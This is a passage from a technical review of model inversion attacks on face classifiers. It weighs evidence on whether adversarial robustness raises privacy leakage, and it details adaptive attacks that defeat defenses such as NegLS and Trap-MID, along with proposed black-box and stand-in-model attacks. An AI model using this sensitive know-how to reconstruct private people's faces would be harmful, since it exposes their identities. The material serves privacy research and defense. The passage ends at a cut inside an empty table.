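The regression also gives an estimate of the tradeoff between privacy and robustness. When attack accuracy is near one half, a one-point change in a predictor changes leakage by about a quarter of its coefficient. The coefficient for robust accuracy at 0.0025 is 12.83, so each extra point of robust accuracy goes with about 3.2 points more leakage. Equivalently, one point less leakage goes with 0.31 points less robust accuracy.

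| Predictor | Coefficient (95% interval) | Robust accuracy lost per point of privacy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | −0.19 (−3.29 to 2.91) | – |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | 12.83 (8.89 to 16.77) | 0.31 points (0.24 to 0.45) |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | 0.74 (0.10 to 1.37) | 5.4 points (2.9 to 58.3) |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 | 4.39 (2.08 to 6.70) | 0.91 points (0.60 to 1.93) |

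The 5.4-point trade-off looks large because it comes from a weak coefficient. The trade-off is the reciprocal of the slope, so it grows as the relationship weakens and becomes infinite if there is none. The coefficient's interval comes close to zero, so the trade-off could be as large as 58.3 points.

Each coefficient also estimates the effect of one predictor with the other three held fixed, but in practice they change together. For example, two TL-DMI models on CelebA with ResNet-152 differ only in whether the first five or the first six layers stay frozen. Freezing five instead of six raises clean accuracy from 68.8 to 81.4 percent, robust accuracy at 0.0005 from 0.2 to 11.9 percent, and attack accuracy from 8.0 to 28.1 percent. Because a single setting changed all three, we can't tell from the data whether robustness itself affected leakage.

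The overlap is greatest between clean accuracy and robust accuracy at the smallest budget, 0.00001. For the 14 models trained without MID, the two differ by less than five percentage points, so the regression can shift weight from one to the other without changing its predictions much. Accuracy may therefore be related to leakage even if the clean-accuracy coefficient is near zero, because the coefficient on robust accuracy can capture that relationship.

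The same problem appears when IF-GMI replaces the Plug-and-Play Attack. The pseudo-R² falls to 0.837, and clean accuracy gets a coefficient of −7.27, which would imply that more accurate models leak less. In the linear version with clean accuracy as the only predictor, the same data show more accurate models leaking more.

The sample is small too. The regression estimates six numbers (an intercept, four slopes and a measure of spread) from 18 models, which come from only four training approaches. Torp and colleagues checked the regression's stability with 56 variants, but variants fitted to the same models can't show whether the relationship holds for others. They also say that the regressions don't prove causation, which they tested separately with anti-adversarial training.

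### Thirty-two other classifiers

Torp and colleagues didn't expect the relationship to hold for defenses that work by disrupting the attacker's gradients. They fitted a separate regression to 12 models with such defenses and got a pseudo-R² of 0.727, barely above the 0.718 from clean accuracy alone.

Smith and colleagues then tested the original equation on 32 classifiers not used to fit it. These cover eight training methods, each applied to ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 on both face datasets. Two are the adversarial training runs with a smaller and a larger budget, and a third is MIDRE, a defense that erases random parts of the training images. The other five work as follows.

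- NegLS trains with negative label smoothing, which makes the classifier overconfident and so gives the attacker less useful gradients.
- Trap-MID plants a hidden trigger pattern for each class. An attack that searches for a high score should find the trigger instead of the person's face.
- RoLSS removes the shortcut connection in the network's last stage, and RoLSS-SSF only weakens it. Both aim to obstruct the gradient.
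- MixUp isn't a privacy defense. It trains on blends of two images and their labels, usually to improve accuracy.

With the published coefficients, the pseudo-R² fell from 0.952 to 0.317. The typical error (the root mean square) was 34 percentage points.

The failure comes partly from extrapolation. The original 18 models had at most 19.4 percent robust accuracy at ε = 0.0025, while the adversarially trained ones have between 62.9 and 89.1 percent. Raising robust accuracy from 5.4 percent, the figure for an undefended ResNet-152, to 89.1 percent adds 10.7 to the predicted log-odds of a successful reconstruction, which multiplies the odds by more than 40,000. The equation therefore predicts near-certain success against the classifier trained with the smaller budget, but the usual evaluator recognized only 67.6 percent of the reconstructions from that classifier.

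NegLS and MIDRE both leaked much less than predicted from their robustness. Another possible explanation for these two results is that the attack failed to find information that was still in the model.

### Adaptive attacks on privacy defenses

To check this, Smith and colleagues attacked every model with the original Plug-and-Play Attack and with the two versions that use smoothed or plain cross-entropy and a learning rate ten times higher. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, the table gives the original attack's result, followed by the strongest result across all three versions. The original attack's results differ slightly from those of Torp and colleagues, partly because these attacks targeted 100 people instead of all 530.

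| Classifier | Usual evaluator | Robust evaluator | Face-embedding distance (lower = more leakage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3 → 96.9% | 46.3 → 76.4% | 0.806 → 0.712 |
| MID | 39.1 → 59.0% | 21.9 → 36.4% | 0.950 → 0.867 |
| BiDO | 75.4 → 87.6% | 49.4 → 65.7% | 0.832 → 0.797 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 → 45.9% | 13.1 → 33.8% | 1.088 → 0.954 |
| NegLS | 10.5 → 69.2% | 6.9 → 47.6% | 1.217 → 0.796 |
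| Trap-MID | 40.1 → 87.3% | 23.2 → 65.5% | 0.980 → 0.777 |
| RoLSS | 47.4 → 63.1% | 47.0 → 58.1% | 0.858 → 0.832 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3 → 49.2% | 35.0 → 46.9% | 0.918 → 0.894 |
| MixUp | 48.8 → 90.6% | 33.1 → 71.9% | 0.932 → 0.725 |

Leakage rises in every row on all three measures, so the result doesn't depend on which evaluator is right. NegLS changes the most. Under the original attack it seemed the most private model in the table, but the adapted attack extracts more from it than from MID or TL-DMI. Trap-MID under the adapted attack leaks more than the undefended classifier does under the original one.

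To anticipate such attacks, the NegLS paper tested its defense against a higher learning rate and against cross-entropy, but not both together. In tests by Smith and colleagues, that combination reached 46.7 percent, and using the smoothed loss instead raised this to 69.2 percent.

Gradient heatmaps from the original attack on NegLS clearly showed the eyes, nose and mouth, even though the attack succeeded only 10.5 percent of the time. This suggested that the model held private information the attack had failed to extract. Trap-MID's gradients were sparse and looked much less like a face, yet it turned out to leak more. A heatmap shows only the gradients along one attack's path, so an unrecognizable one is not evidence of privacy.

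The size of the increase depends on the dataset and the attack. On CelebA with ResNet-152, the figure for NegLS rose only from 34.0 to 35.9 percent. For Trap-MID it rose from 9.2 to 30.2 percent, still far below the undefended classifier's 69.5 percent. Either Trap-MID gives some real protection there, or a better attack has yet to be found. The same changes weakened IF-GMI against most models. They helped it slightly against the two RoLSS variants and substantially only against NegLS, where the figure rose from 8.7 to 53.2 percent.

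### The regression after refitting

Smith and colleagues next refitted the regression on 16 models: undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI versions of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 on each dataset. They did this four times, changing only the leakage measure, and used each equation to predict leakage in the 32 held-out models.

| Measure of leakage | Pseudo-R², 16 fitted models | Pseudo-R², 32 held-out models | Typical error, held-out models |
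|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, usual evaluator | 0.818 | 0.598 | 28.1 points |
| Strongest attack, usual evaluator | 0.736 | 0.655 | 20.5 points |
| Original attack, robust evaluator | 0.730 | 0.701 | 16.4 points |
| Strongest attack, robust evaluator | 0.672 | 0.740 | 15.6 points |

They conclude that the link between robustness and leakage is general, and that weak attacks and a poorly chosen evaluator had obscured it. The fit does improve with each change to the attacks or evaluator, as measured on 32 held-out models that were not used to estimate the coefficients.

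The 0.598 in the top row overstates how well the regression predicts, because a squared correlation is not lowered by predictions that are consistently too high, as these were. The 32 measured attack accuracies have a standard deviation of about 19 points, so guessing their average for every model would have produced a smaller error than the regression's 28.1. With both changes, the standard deviation is about 26 points and the error is 15.6, so that regression has predictive value.

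Three ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub show where the improvement comes from. The predictions follow from entering each model's accuracies into the fitted equations.

| Classifier | Original attack, usual evaluator: predicted / measured | Strongest attack, robust evaluator: predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|
| NegLS | 60% / 10.5% | 62% / 47.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.031 | 96% / 43.0% | 98% / 96.0% |
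| Trap-MID | 28% / 40.1% | 49% / 65.5% |

The better attack closed most of the gap for NegLS, while the change of evaluator closed most of it for the adversarially trained classifier. The second result is weaker confirmation because no one has established which evaluator is closer to human judgment for such classifiers. It is also somewhat circular, because robust accuracy reflects how much a classifier relies on robust features, and the robust evaluator responds mainly to robust features in the reconstruction. Robust accuracy and the robust evaluator's scores would therefore be correlated to some extent even if people couldn't recognize the faces.

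Eight of the 32 held-out models are adversarially trained classifiers, and these have by far the highest robust accuracy at 0.0025. Recalculating the fit from Smith and colleagues' published figures shows how much it depends on these eight. The table compares the full equation with clean accuracy alone, using the strongest attack and the robust evaluator.

| Held-out models | Full equation | Clean accuracy alone |
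|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Without the 8 adversarially trained models | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Also without 4 models below 60% clean accuracy | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Robustness greatly improves the prediction across all 32 models, but among the 24 privacy-defense and MixUp models, the full equation does worse than clean accuracy alone. Much of what remains comes from four RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF models on CelebA, which recognize their training subjects so poorly that they have little to leak. A regression fitted to these 24 models might find some role for robustness, but the equation fitted to the other 16 doesn't generalize to them. The held-out test therefore mainly shows that adversarially trained classifiers leak more than the others, as measured by the robust evaluator, which the direct comparisons already showed.

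The individual coefficients don't replicate in the refits either. Robust accuracy at 0.00001 had a coefficient of 4.39 in the original regression, but its coefficient is negative in all four refits. With the original attack and the usual evaluator, the coefficient at 0.0025 drops from 12.83 to 3.43, so gaining a point of privacy would mean giving up about 1.2 points instead of 0.31. Such instability is typical of correlated predictors in small samples, and it makes the published trade-off rates unreliable for designing a classifier.

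Smith and colleagues also fitted the equation to all 52 of their models, including the anti-adversarially trained ones. The pseudo-R² was 0.697 with the usual evaluator and 0.773 with the robust one, but using every model in the fit left none for an independent test.

### Fragile classifiers that leak

Even if robust classifiers leak more, a fragile classifier is not necessarily private. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, Trap-MID has zero robust accuracy at ε = 0.0005, a perturbation of about one eighth of a brightness step, yet the strongest attack reaches 87.3 percent. With DenseNet-169, its robust accuracy is also zero at that budget, and the strongest attack reaches 84.3 percent. MixUp has zero robust accuracy at ε = 0.0025 on both networks, and the strongest attack on the ResNet-152 version reaches 90.6 percent.

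Trap-MID and TL-DMI have almost the same robustness on FaceScrub with ResNet-152. Both score zero at 0.0025 and 0.0005, and at 0.00001 Trap-MID scores 85.6 percent and TL-DMI 83.6 percent. Trap-MID is also 3.5 points more accurate on ordinary photographs. Given these figures, the equation for the strongest attack and the usual evaluator predicts that Trap-MID will leak 8 points more than TL-DMI, but the measured difference is 41 points.

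Robust accuracy and leakage depend on different properties of a classifier. Robust accuracy measures the worst case, so it can fall to zero if tiny changes in a single direction flip the prediction. An inversion attack needs only some direction that leads to the right face. A classifier can have both kinds of direction, and Trap-MID's hidden triggers may be a deliberate way to add the first kind without removing the second.

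The same thing would happen in the 101-pixel example if it had 400 faint pixels instead of 100. The standard classifier's robust accuracy would fall from 45.5 to 21.5 percent, but its weight on the visible pixel wouldn't change. An attacker whose generator can draw only that pixel would therefore recover as much as before. Privacy in this example would improve only if the classifier relied less on the visible pixel.

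This may also explain why the regression worked so well on the original defenses. TL-DMI may make a model use visible features less and faint ones more, so that robust accuracy tracks both changes. If a method adds fragile patterns but keeps the visible ones, robust accuracy no longer tracks both.

### Gradient alignment as a predictor

The alignment score should predict leakage more directly than robust accuracy, because it measures how much of the classifier's gradient the attacker's generator can follow. Smith and colleagues calculated it for every model during the original Plug-and-Play Attack. The calculation takes a lot of compute, so each score is an average of only 450 measurements, taken at six points in the search for a few reconstructions of each of 15 people. The table gives the scores for ResNet-152.

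| Classifier | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, smaller budget | 0.420 | 0.447 |
| Adversarially trained, larger budget | 0.393 | 0.514 |
| NegLS | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| BiDO | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 0.192 | 0.103 |
| RoLSS | 0.180 | 0.105 |
| Undefended | 0.144 | 0.158 |
| MID | 0.101 | 0.153 |
| MixUp | 0.077 | 0.078 |
| TL-DMI | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| Trap-MID | 0.011 | 0.014 |

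The adversarially trained classifiers score very differently from the rest. TL-DMI and Trap-MID score below the roughly 0.058 expected of a random direction, so their gradients evidently concentrate on patterns that the generator can't produce.

However, the alignment score predicted leakage poorly. Higher alignment was associated with more leakage, but the pseudo-R² was only 0.244 on the 16 fitted models and 0.085 on the 32 held-out ones. On FaceScrub, NegLS has a higher score than the undefended classifier, yet the original attack's accuracy was 10.5 percent on NegLS and 82.3 percent on the undefended classifier. Trap-MID has the lowest score in the table, but its attack accuracy was 40.1 percent.

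The comparison with robust accuracy is somewhat unfair. The alignment regression used the original attack and the usual evaluator, so its 0.085 should be compared with the 0.598 for robustness, not the 0.740. It also left out clean accuracy, which the robustness regression included. That omission matters for models such as the RoLSS version of DenseNet-169 on CelebA. Its alignment score of 0.241 is higher than the undefended model's 0.214, but it identifies only 27.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, and the attack succeeds 3.4 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues found that alignment stayed nearly constant across models of different accuracy, so the two measures should provide different information and might predict leakage better together.

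Alignment depends on the attack as well as the classifier. Peng and colleagues raised it without retraining, by averaging the gradient over 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of each generated face. Against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, this raised the Plug-and-Play Attack's accuracy from 81.5 to 93.8 percent and its running time by about 60 percent. A low score may therefore reflect the gradients one attack used, and another attack could get better ones from the same model.

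A regression that assumes a steady increase would also miss the rise and fall in leakage that Peng and colleagues found when they trained for higher alignment. Attack accuracy rose from 77.9 to 80.8 percent, then dropped to 69.7 percent as the classifier became less accurate.

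## Interventions: training models toward or away from recognizable features

The regressions can't show whether fragile features make a classifier private or merely accompany privacy. A more direct test is to change which features a classifier relies on and measure how its leakage changes. Torp and colleagues trained classifiers to depend on non-robust features. Peng and colleagues took the opposite approach, training classifiers to have gradients that an image generator can follow.

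### Anti-adversarial training

Torp and colleagues call their method anti-adversarial training. It adds one term to the ordinary loss:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · min over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y′) ], where y′ ≠ y

Here y′ is a wrong class chosen at random, and λ is the weight of the extra term. In adversarial training, the perturbation δ raises the loss and the weights θ lower it, whereas in this formula both lower it. The perturbation makes the wrong class as likely as possible within the budget, and the weight update then makes that class even more likely. When λ is zero, the formula becomes ordinary training.

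For a face classifier, one training step runs as follows.

1. Take a photograph of person A and pick another person, B, at random.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find a tiny perturbation that raises the classifier's score for B. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, Torp and colleagues took three steps with a budget of 0.00015, a small fraction of one brightness step.
3. Compute the loss on the original photograph with the label A.
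4. Compute the loss on the perturbed photograph with the label B, and multiply it by λ, which was 0.04 here.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights to lower the sum.

Suppose the classifier gives A a score of 0.9 on the original and B a score of 0.3 on the perturbed copy. The losses are 0.105 and 1.204, so the total is 0.105 + 0.04 × 1.204, or about 0.154. Both pictures look like A to a person, so visible features don't help the classifier predict the label B. It can lower the extra loss only by responding more strongly to the faint pattern.

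The perturbations here come from the classifier being trained, whereas those in Ilyas and colleagues' mislabeled pictures came from a standard network that had already been trained. The extra term could therefore amplify any faint pattern the classifier responds to, including patterns that real photographs of B don't contain.

### The randomized comparison

Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 classifiers on FaceScrub, randomly assigning half to ordinary training (λ = 0) and half to λ = 0.04. The Plug-and-Play Attack succeeded 84 percent of the time against the ordinary classifiers and 6.5 percent against those trained with λ = 0.04, a 77-fold reduction in the odds. Average face-embedding distance rose from 0.786 to 1.216. The drop in attack accuracy has a 95 percent interval of about ±3 percentage points, so variation between training runs can't explain it.

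The extra term may not have been the only difference. For this network, anti-adversarial training used an initial learning rate of 0.0004 instead of the usual 0.001. Accuracy also became unstable in later epochs, so Torp and colleagues saved models when validation accuracy reached a chosen range, instead of keeping the epoch with the lowest validation loss as they normally do. They don't specify whether the five control models followed the same schedule. The learning rate can matter, since they found that lowering it for the MID defense improved privacy at similar accuracy. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain a 78-point drop.

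They also varied the weight on the extra term.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 9.9% | 30.7% |
| 0.04 | 93.9% | 5.8% | 11.9% |
| 0.06 | 93.1% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 0.10 | 92.1% | 6.4% | 14.6% |
| 0.15 | 89.9% | 7.1% | 3.6% |

Nearly all of the effect is present at the smallest weight. Between 0.04 and 0.15, leakage barely changes, and the least robust model in the table leaks slightly more than the one at 0.04. These small differences may be noise, because each row is a single model and the attack covered only 75 people, except at λ = 0.04, where it covered all 530. Torp and colleagues describe the loss of robustness as tunable, but weights below 0.01 would test that better, because they would show whether leakage falls gradually as reliance on faint patterns grows or drops all at once.

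### The price in robustness

The table compares the λ = 0.04 model with an undefended one. Square is the random-search attack in AutoAttack.

| Perturbation budget | Undefended, all attacks | Undefended, Square only | Anti-adversarial, all attacks | Anti-adversarial, Square only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 11.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.0005 | 89.9% | 95.5% | 0% | 51.6% |
| 0.0025 | 12.2% | 89.4% | 0% | 10.1% |
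| 0.031 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 3.8% |

An attacker with the model's weights can fool the anti-adversarially trained classifier on most photographs with a perturbation of about 1/400 of a brightness step, but its clean accuracy is only two points below the undefended model's.

The added fragility matters more against an attacker limited to very small changes. At a perturbation size of 0.0025, random search leaves the undefended model 89.4 percent accurate and the defended model only 10.1 percent accurate. At 0.031, both models fail almost completely, so the added fragility makes no difference.

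The original paper presented anti-adversarial training as a better defense than existing ones. Smith and colleagues, including Torp, later described it as a tool for studying the tradeoff, not as a practical defense.

### Stronger attacks and other networks

Anti-adversarial training remained effective against the adaptive attacks that Smith and colleagues used to expose weaknesses in NegLS. On FaceScrub, neither adapted version of the Plug-and-Play Attack exceeded the original's accuracy of 5.8 percent. On CelebA, the highest attack accuracy rose from 4.9 to 5.5 percent. The choice of evaluator also makes little difference. The robust evaluator recognized 4.2 percent of the original attack's reconstructions on FaceScrub and 5.9 percent on CelebA.

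However, Smith and colleagues didn't design these generic adaptations around anti-adversarial training, and a different attack already does much better in some settings. The table gives Torp and colleagues' results for undefended classifiers, then for anti-adversarially trained ones.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Plug-and-Play Attack | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 95.8 → 93.9% | 88.2 → 5.8% | 98.7 → 8.4% |
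| FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 | 94.7 → 93.3% | 89.0 → 5.8% | 98.3 → 12.4% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | 95.0 → 92.1% | 90.1 → 11.0% | 98.3 → 28.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 83.8 → 81.9% | 49.7 → 4.9% | 79.3 → 18.8% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-169 | 85.6 → 83.6% | 50.3 → 8.6% | 82.0 → 38.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18, weaker setting | 85.9 → 82.5% | 63.4 → 29.6% | 91.3 → 78.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18, stronger setting | 85.9 → 78.7% | 63.4 → 15.5% | 91.3 → 61.7% |

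The protection is much weaker on the smaller network. Both CelebA versions of ResNet-18 have zero robust accuracy at ε = 0.0005, just like the ResNet-152 models, yet IF-GMI succeeds against them 78.3 and 61.7 percent of the time, so making a classifier fragile at that budget is evidently not enough to make it private. The method is also not always the best available defense. On the same network and dataset, TL-DMI with five frozen layers reached 83.1 percent clean accuracy and a 75.0 percent attack success rate under IF-GMI, both better than the method's weaker setting.

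### Training for higher alignment

Peng and colleagues ran the opposite intervention. At each private photograph, they rewarded the classifier for gradients that lie in the tangent space of the data manifold, which they estimated with Stable Diffusion:

L = cross-entropy − β · ‖P Σᵢ∇ₓfᵢ‖ / ‖Σᵢ∇ₓfᵢ‖

Here fᵢ is the logit of class i, P is the projection onto the estimated tangent space, and β is the weight of the reward. The fraction is the alignment score of the summed logit gradients. Scoring each class separately would be more direct but would take one projection per class for every photograph.

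They fine-tuned ordinary VGG16 and FaceNet classifiers with this loss on 64×64-pixel face images. They then attacked models from different points in fine-tuning with a generator-based method that raises the chosen person's logit. The table shows the FaceNet results. The last column gives the distance from reconstructions to the nearest private photographs, so lower values mean more leakage.

| Model | Alignment in training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Distance to private photographs |
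|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% | 1,452 |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% | 1,414 |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% | 1,408 |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% | 1,614 |

Peng and colleagues didn't hold clean accuracy constant, and it fell at every step. This strengthens their case for models A and B, because less accurate classifiers usually leak less, but these two leak slightly more than the ordinary one. Model C is harder to interpret, because its lower leakage could come from its lower accuracy or from alignment becoming less useful at high levels.

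The gain is small, at most 2.8 points between single models. Alignment also increased with the amount of fine-tuning, so a better control would be a classifier fine-tuned for just as long with β set to zero.

Summing the logits is also a problem because a network can add the same input-dependent amount to every logit, which changes the gradient of the sum but not the softmax scores. Training could therefore raise the alignment score through a pattern common to all faces, which would reveal nothing about any one person. Alignment with the attacker's generator also rises, but that doesn't rule this out, because the attack follows a single logit, which would include the common pattern too. Measuring alignment on the differences between logits would avoid the problem.

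The experiment supports a modest causal link between alignment and leakage. It doesn't test robustness directly, although Ganz and colleagues' results make it plausible that the aligned models also became more robust.

### Memorization as a rival explanation

MID, BiDO and TL-DMI are based on a different theory, that a classifier leaks because it holds too much information about its training photographs. Torp and colleagues tested this theory in three ways.

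A ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub photographs with randomly reassigned labels had no consistent faces to learn, so it had to memorize which label went with which photograph. It reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training set and 0.1 percent on the test set. The Plug-and-Play Attack's reconstructions from this model had a face-embedding distance of 1.249, compared with 0.768 for an ordinary model.

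So memorization alone is not enough for this attack to succeed. But the attack relies on features that a class's photographs share, and shuffling the labels leaves each class with photographs of many different people and no common face to recover. The result doesn't show whether another attack could extract individual photographs from the same network, or whether memorization adds to leakage when the labels are correct.

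Torp and colleagues next trained a classifier on photographs with most of their pixels deleted. To choose which pixels to keep, they put a layer of adjustable weights, one group per pixel, in front of a network and penalized those weights until most reached zero. They then discarded that network, deleted the pixels whose weights were zero from every training photograph, and trained a new network on the remaining pixels.

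| ResNet-152 on FaceScrub | Pixels deleted | Clean accuracy | Plug-and-Play Attack | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 95.8% | 88.1% | 98.7% |
| Undefended, stopped early | 0% | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| Deleted pixels | 97.8% | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |
| TL-DMI | 0% | 91.1% | 16.3% | 42.0% |

The fair comparison is with the undefended model stopped early, because its accuracy is similar to that of the deleted-pixel model. Deleting 97.8 percent of the pixels lowered attack accuracy by only about four points, from 63.4 to 59.2 percent. The deleted-pixel model leaked slightly more by face-embedding distance, where lower means more leakage, scoring 0.819 against 0.852 for the undefended model. On ResNet-18, deletion helped somewhat more, lowering attack accuracy from 62.0 to 54.6 percent.

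The deletion is less drastic than the percentage suggests. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so about 1,100 remain, slightly more than in a whole CIFAR-10 image. Neighboring pixels are usually similar, and the selection kept the ones most useful for telling people apart. Much of the information about each face therefore survived, as the 91.0 percent accuracy confirms. The experiment shows that a classifier can leak a likeness without being trained on fine detail, but it does not show that leakage is independent of how much the classifier has learned about a face.

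It also exposes a gap in some privacy guarantees. One line of work measures privacy by the minimum variance of an attacker's estimates of the training data, assuming the estimates are unbiased (correct on average whatever the true data are). The deleted pixels don't affect the classifier, so no unbiased estimate of them exists, and the theory treats them as perfectly protected. But an attacker can use biased estimates from a face generator, which has learned what faces look like and can fill in plausible skin and hair around the features the classifier reveals.

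**A dependence measure.** BiDO measures the dependence between the input X and a layer's features Z with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC:

HSIC(X, Z) = ‖ E[φ(X)ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ ‖²

The functions φ and ψ turn images X and features Z into long lists of nonlinear measurements. If X and Z are independent, the average of the products of these measurements equals the product of their averages, so the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is zero. Torp and colleagues computed HSIC after each of ResNet-152's four main blocks.

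| Classifier | Attack accuracy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| BiDO, usual weights | 78.0% | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| BiDO, new weights | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |

With its usual weights, BiDO doesn't lower HSIC, the measure of dependence between inputs and features that it was designed to lower. Torp and colleagues removed the term that rewards dependence between features and output, and cut the weight on input dependence from 0.05 to 0.001. HSIC fell sharply in three of the four blocks, but the attack still succeeded 81.5 percent of the time. TL-DMI protected the model far better while leaving HSIC almost unchanged.

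These results make HSIC a poor guide to inversion risk, but they are weaker evidence about how much information the features contain overall. Each block computes its features from the previous block's output, so a later block can't contain information about the photograph that an earlier one has lost. HSIC rises from 9.3 after block 3 to 71.8 after block 4, so the low values in the early blocks can't mean that those blocks had discarded most of the information.

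Together, the three tests rule out the simplest version of the rival theory, in which more memorization always means more inversion. Leakage could still depend on how much a classifier has learned about the visible features that a person's photographs share. This narrower version of the theory is close to Torp and colleagues' explanation.

### Removed information or misleading gradients

Anti-adversarial training could lower attack accuracy in two ways. The classifier might stop using visible facial features, which would leave less for the attack to recover. Or it might keep using them, but with faint patterns dominating its gradient and misdirecting the attack.

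A variation on the 101-pixel example shows that robust accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities. The table gives robust accuracy at the same budget as before, 0.25.

| Classifier | Weight on visible pixel | Weight on each faint pixel | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.2 | 98.7% | 45.5% |
| Visible pixel kept | 1 | 2 | 98.0% | 32.2% |
| Visible pixel dropped | 0 | 2 | 97.7% | 30.9% |

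The last two classifiers have nearly the same accuracy and robustness. But an attacker whose generator can draw only the visible pixel recovers that pixel from one of them as easily as from the standard classifier, and recovers nothing from the other.

There is reason to think that anti-adversarially trained face classifiers keep some visible features. Torp and colleagues kept the ordinary loss because they believed non-robust features alone can't give competitive accuracy on high-resolution faces. If they are right, a classifier with 93.9 percent accuracy must still use some robust features. IF-GMI succeeded on CelebA with ResNet-18, which is direct evidence that much of the information survived there. Every published attack has done badly on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, which is consistent with either explanation.

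Anti-adversarial training does not break the classifier's gradients in the way that some defenses do. At ε = 0.00001, a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss cuts accuracy to 12.7 percent, while random search leaves it at 89.7 percent. By contrast, NegLS on FaceScrub kept 78.2 percent accuracy at ε = 0.031 under the same gradient attack but only 0.4 percent under random search, a sign that its gradient is uninformative. The anti-adversarially trained classifier's gradient accurately describes how its scores change, but it could still be a poor guide to what a person's face looks like.

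Several tests could help to settle the question.

- **Transferred reconstructions.** A researcher could take good reconstructions from an undefended classifier and show them to the anti-adversarially trained one. If it assigned them to the right people, it would still be using visible features. Mejia and colleagues did something similar when they gave a standard network the bird reconstructed from a robust one.
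- **A stand-in model.** An attacker could label public faces with the target's scores, train a second network on them, and invert that network instead. Adversarial training of the stand-in would discourage it from copying the faint patterns. A recognizable likeness of a private person would then show that the target's answers had given it away.
- **Black-box search.** An attacker could search the generator's codes using only the target's scores. Success would show that the gradients had been the obstacle. Failure would be harder to interpret, because faint patterns in the generated pictures could distort the scores as well.
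- **Averaged gradients.** Peng and colleagues' method of averaging gradients over altered copies of a picture suits this problem, since faint patterns may cancel out while facial features remain.

Neither Torp and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues ran a black-box or transfer attack on these classifiers. Torp and colleagues used only white-box attacks because they thought these were probably stronger on high-resolution images. That makes sense for estimating the worst case, but even a weaker attack can help explain why an attack fails if it doesn't depend on the same gradients.

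### Raising robustness instead of lowering it

Even if anti-adversarial training removes visible features, it doesn't follow that adversarial training increases leakage. In the 101-pixel example, a model that drops the visible pixel leaks nothing to a generator-based attacker. Adversarial training drops the faint pixels instead, which gives that attacker nothing new, so leakage stays the same.

The two kinds of training also use very different perturbation budgets. On FaceScrub, Smith and colleagues' adversarial training used budgets of 0.01 and 0.031, roughly 67 and 207 times the 0.00015 that Torp and colleagues used for ResNet-152. A classifier's response to the smallest patterns may affect inversion differently from its response to larger ones.

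Training away from robust features cut attack accuracy by 78 points, leaving little leakage by both evaluators' measures. Training for alignment raised attack accuracy by less than 3 points before it fell. For adversarial training, even the direction of the change depends on the evaluator. Testing a series of classifiers with matched clean accuracy, from anti-adversarial through standard to adversarial training, would show whether leakage keeps rising with robustness or levels off near the standard model.

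## Evidence on individual records: membership inference and gradient inversion

Researchers have used two attacks to test whether robust training also exposes individual photographs in the training set, since a reconstructed likeness of a class can't show this. Membership inference means guessing whether a given record was in the training set, and gradient inversion means rebuilding images from a user's training updates.

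### Membership inference against six defenses

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) attacked classifiers trained on three image datasets: Yale Face, with 1,900 training photographs of 38 people under varied lighting; Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing; and CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for Yale Face and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST.

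They tested six defenses. Three are forms of adversarial training: Mądry and colleagues' method, a version that penalizes large perturbations instead of forbidding them, and TRADES, which penalizes any difference between the predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy. The other three are provable defenses. These calculate an upper limit on the loss that any perturbation within the budget could cause, rather than searching for a harmful one, and train the network to lower that limit. One of them, interval bound propagation (IBP), gives each pixel a range of possible values and calculates layer by layer how far the outputs could move.

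In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that an image was in the training set if the classifier's score for the correct class is above a threshold. Song and colleagues added two attacks designed for robust models. In one, the attacker perturbs the image to lower its score, then applies the threshold to the lowered score. The other works on models with provable defenses and applies the threshold to the lowest score that the defense's calculation can't rule out.

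Half of the tested images were members of the training set, so random guessing is right 50 percent of the time. The membership advantage is twice the accuracy above that level:

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 50%)

The table gives the most accurate of these attacks for each classifier. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under projected gradient descent.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary test accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Membership accuracy | Advantage |
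|---|---|---|---|---|---|
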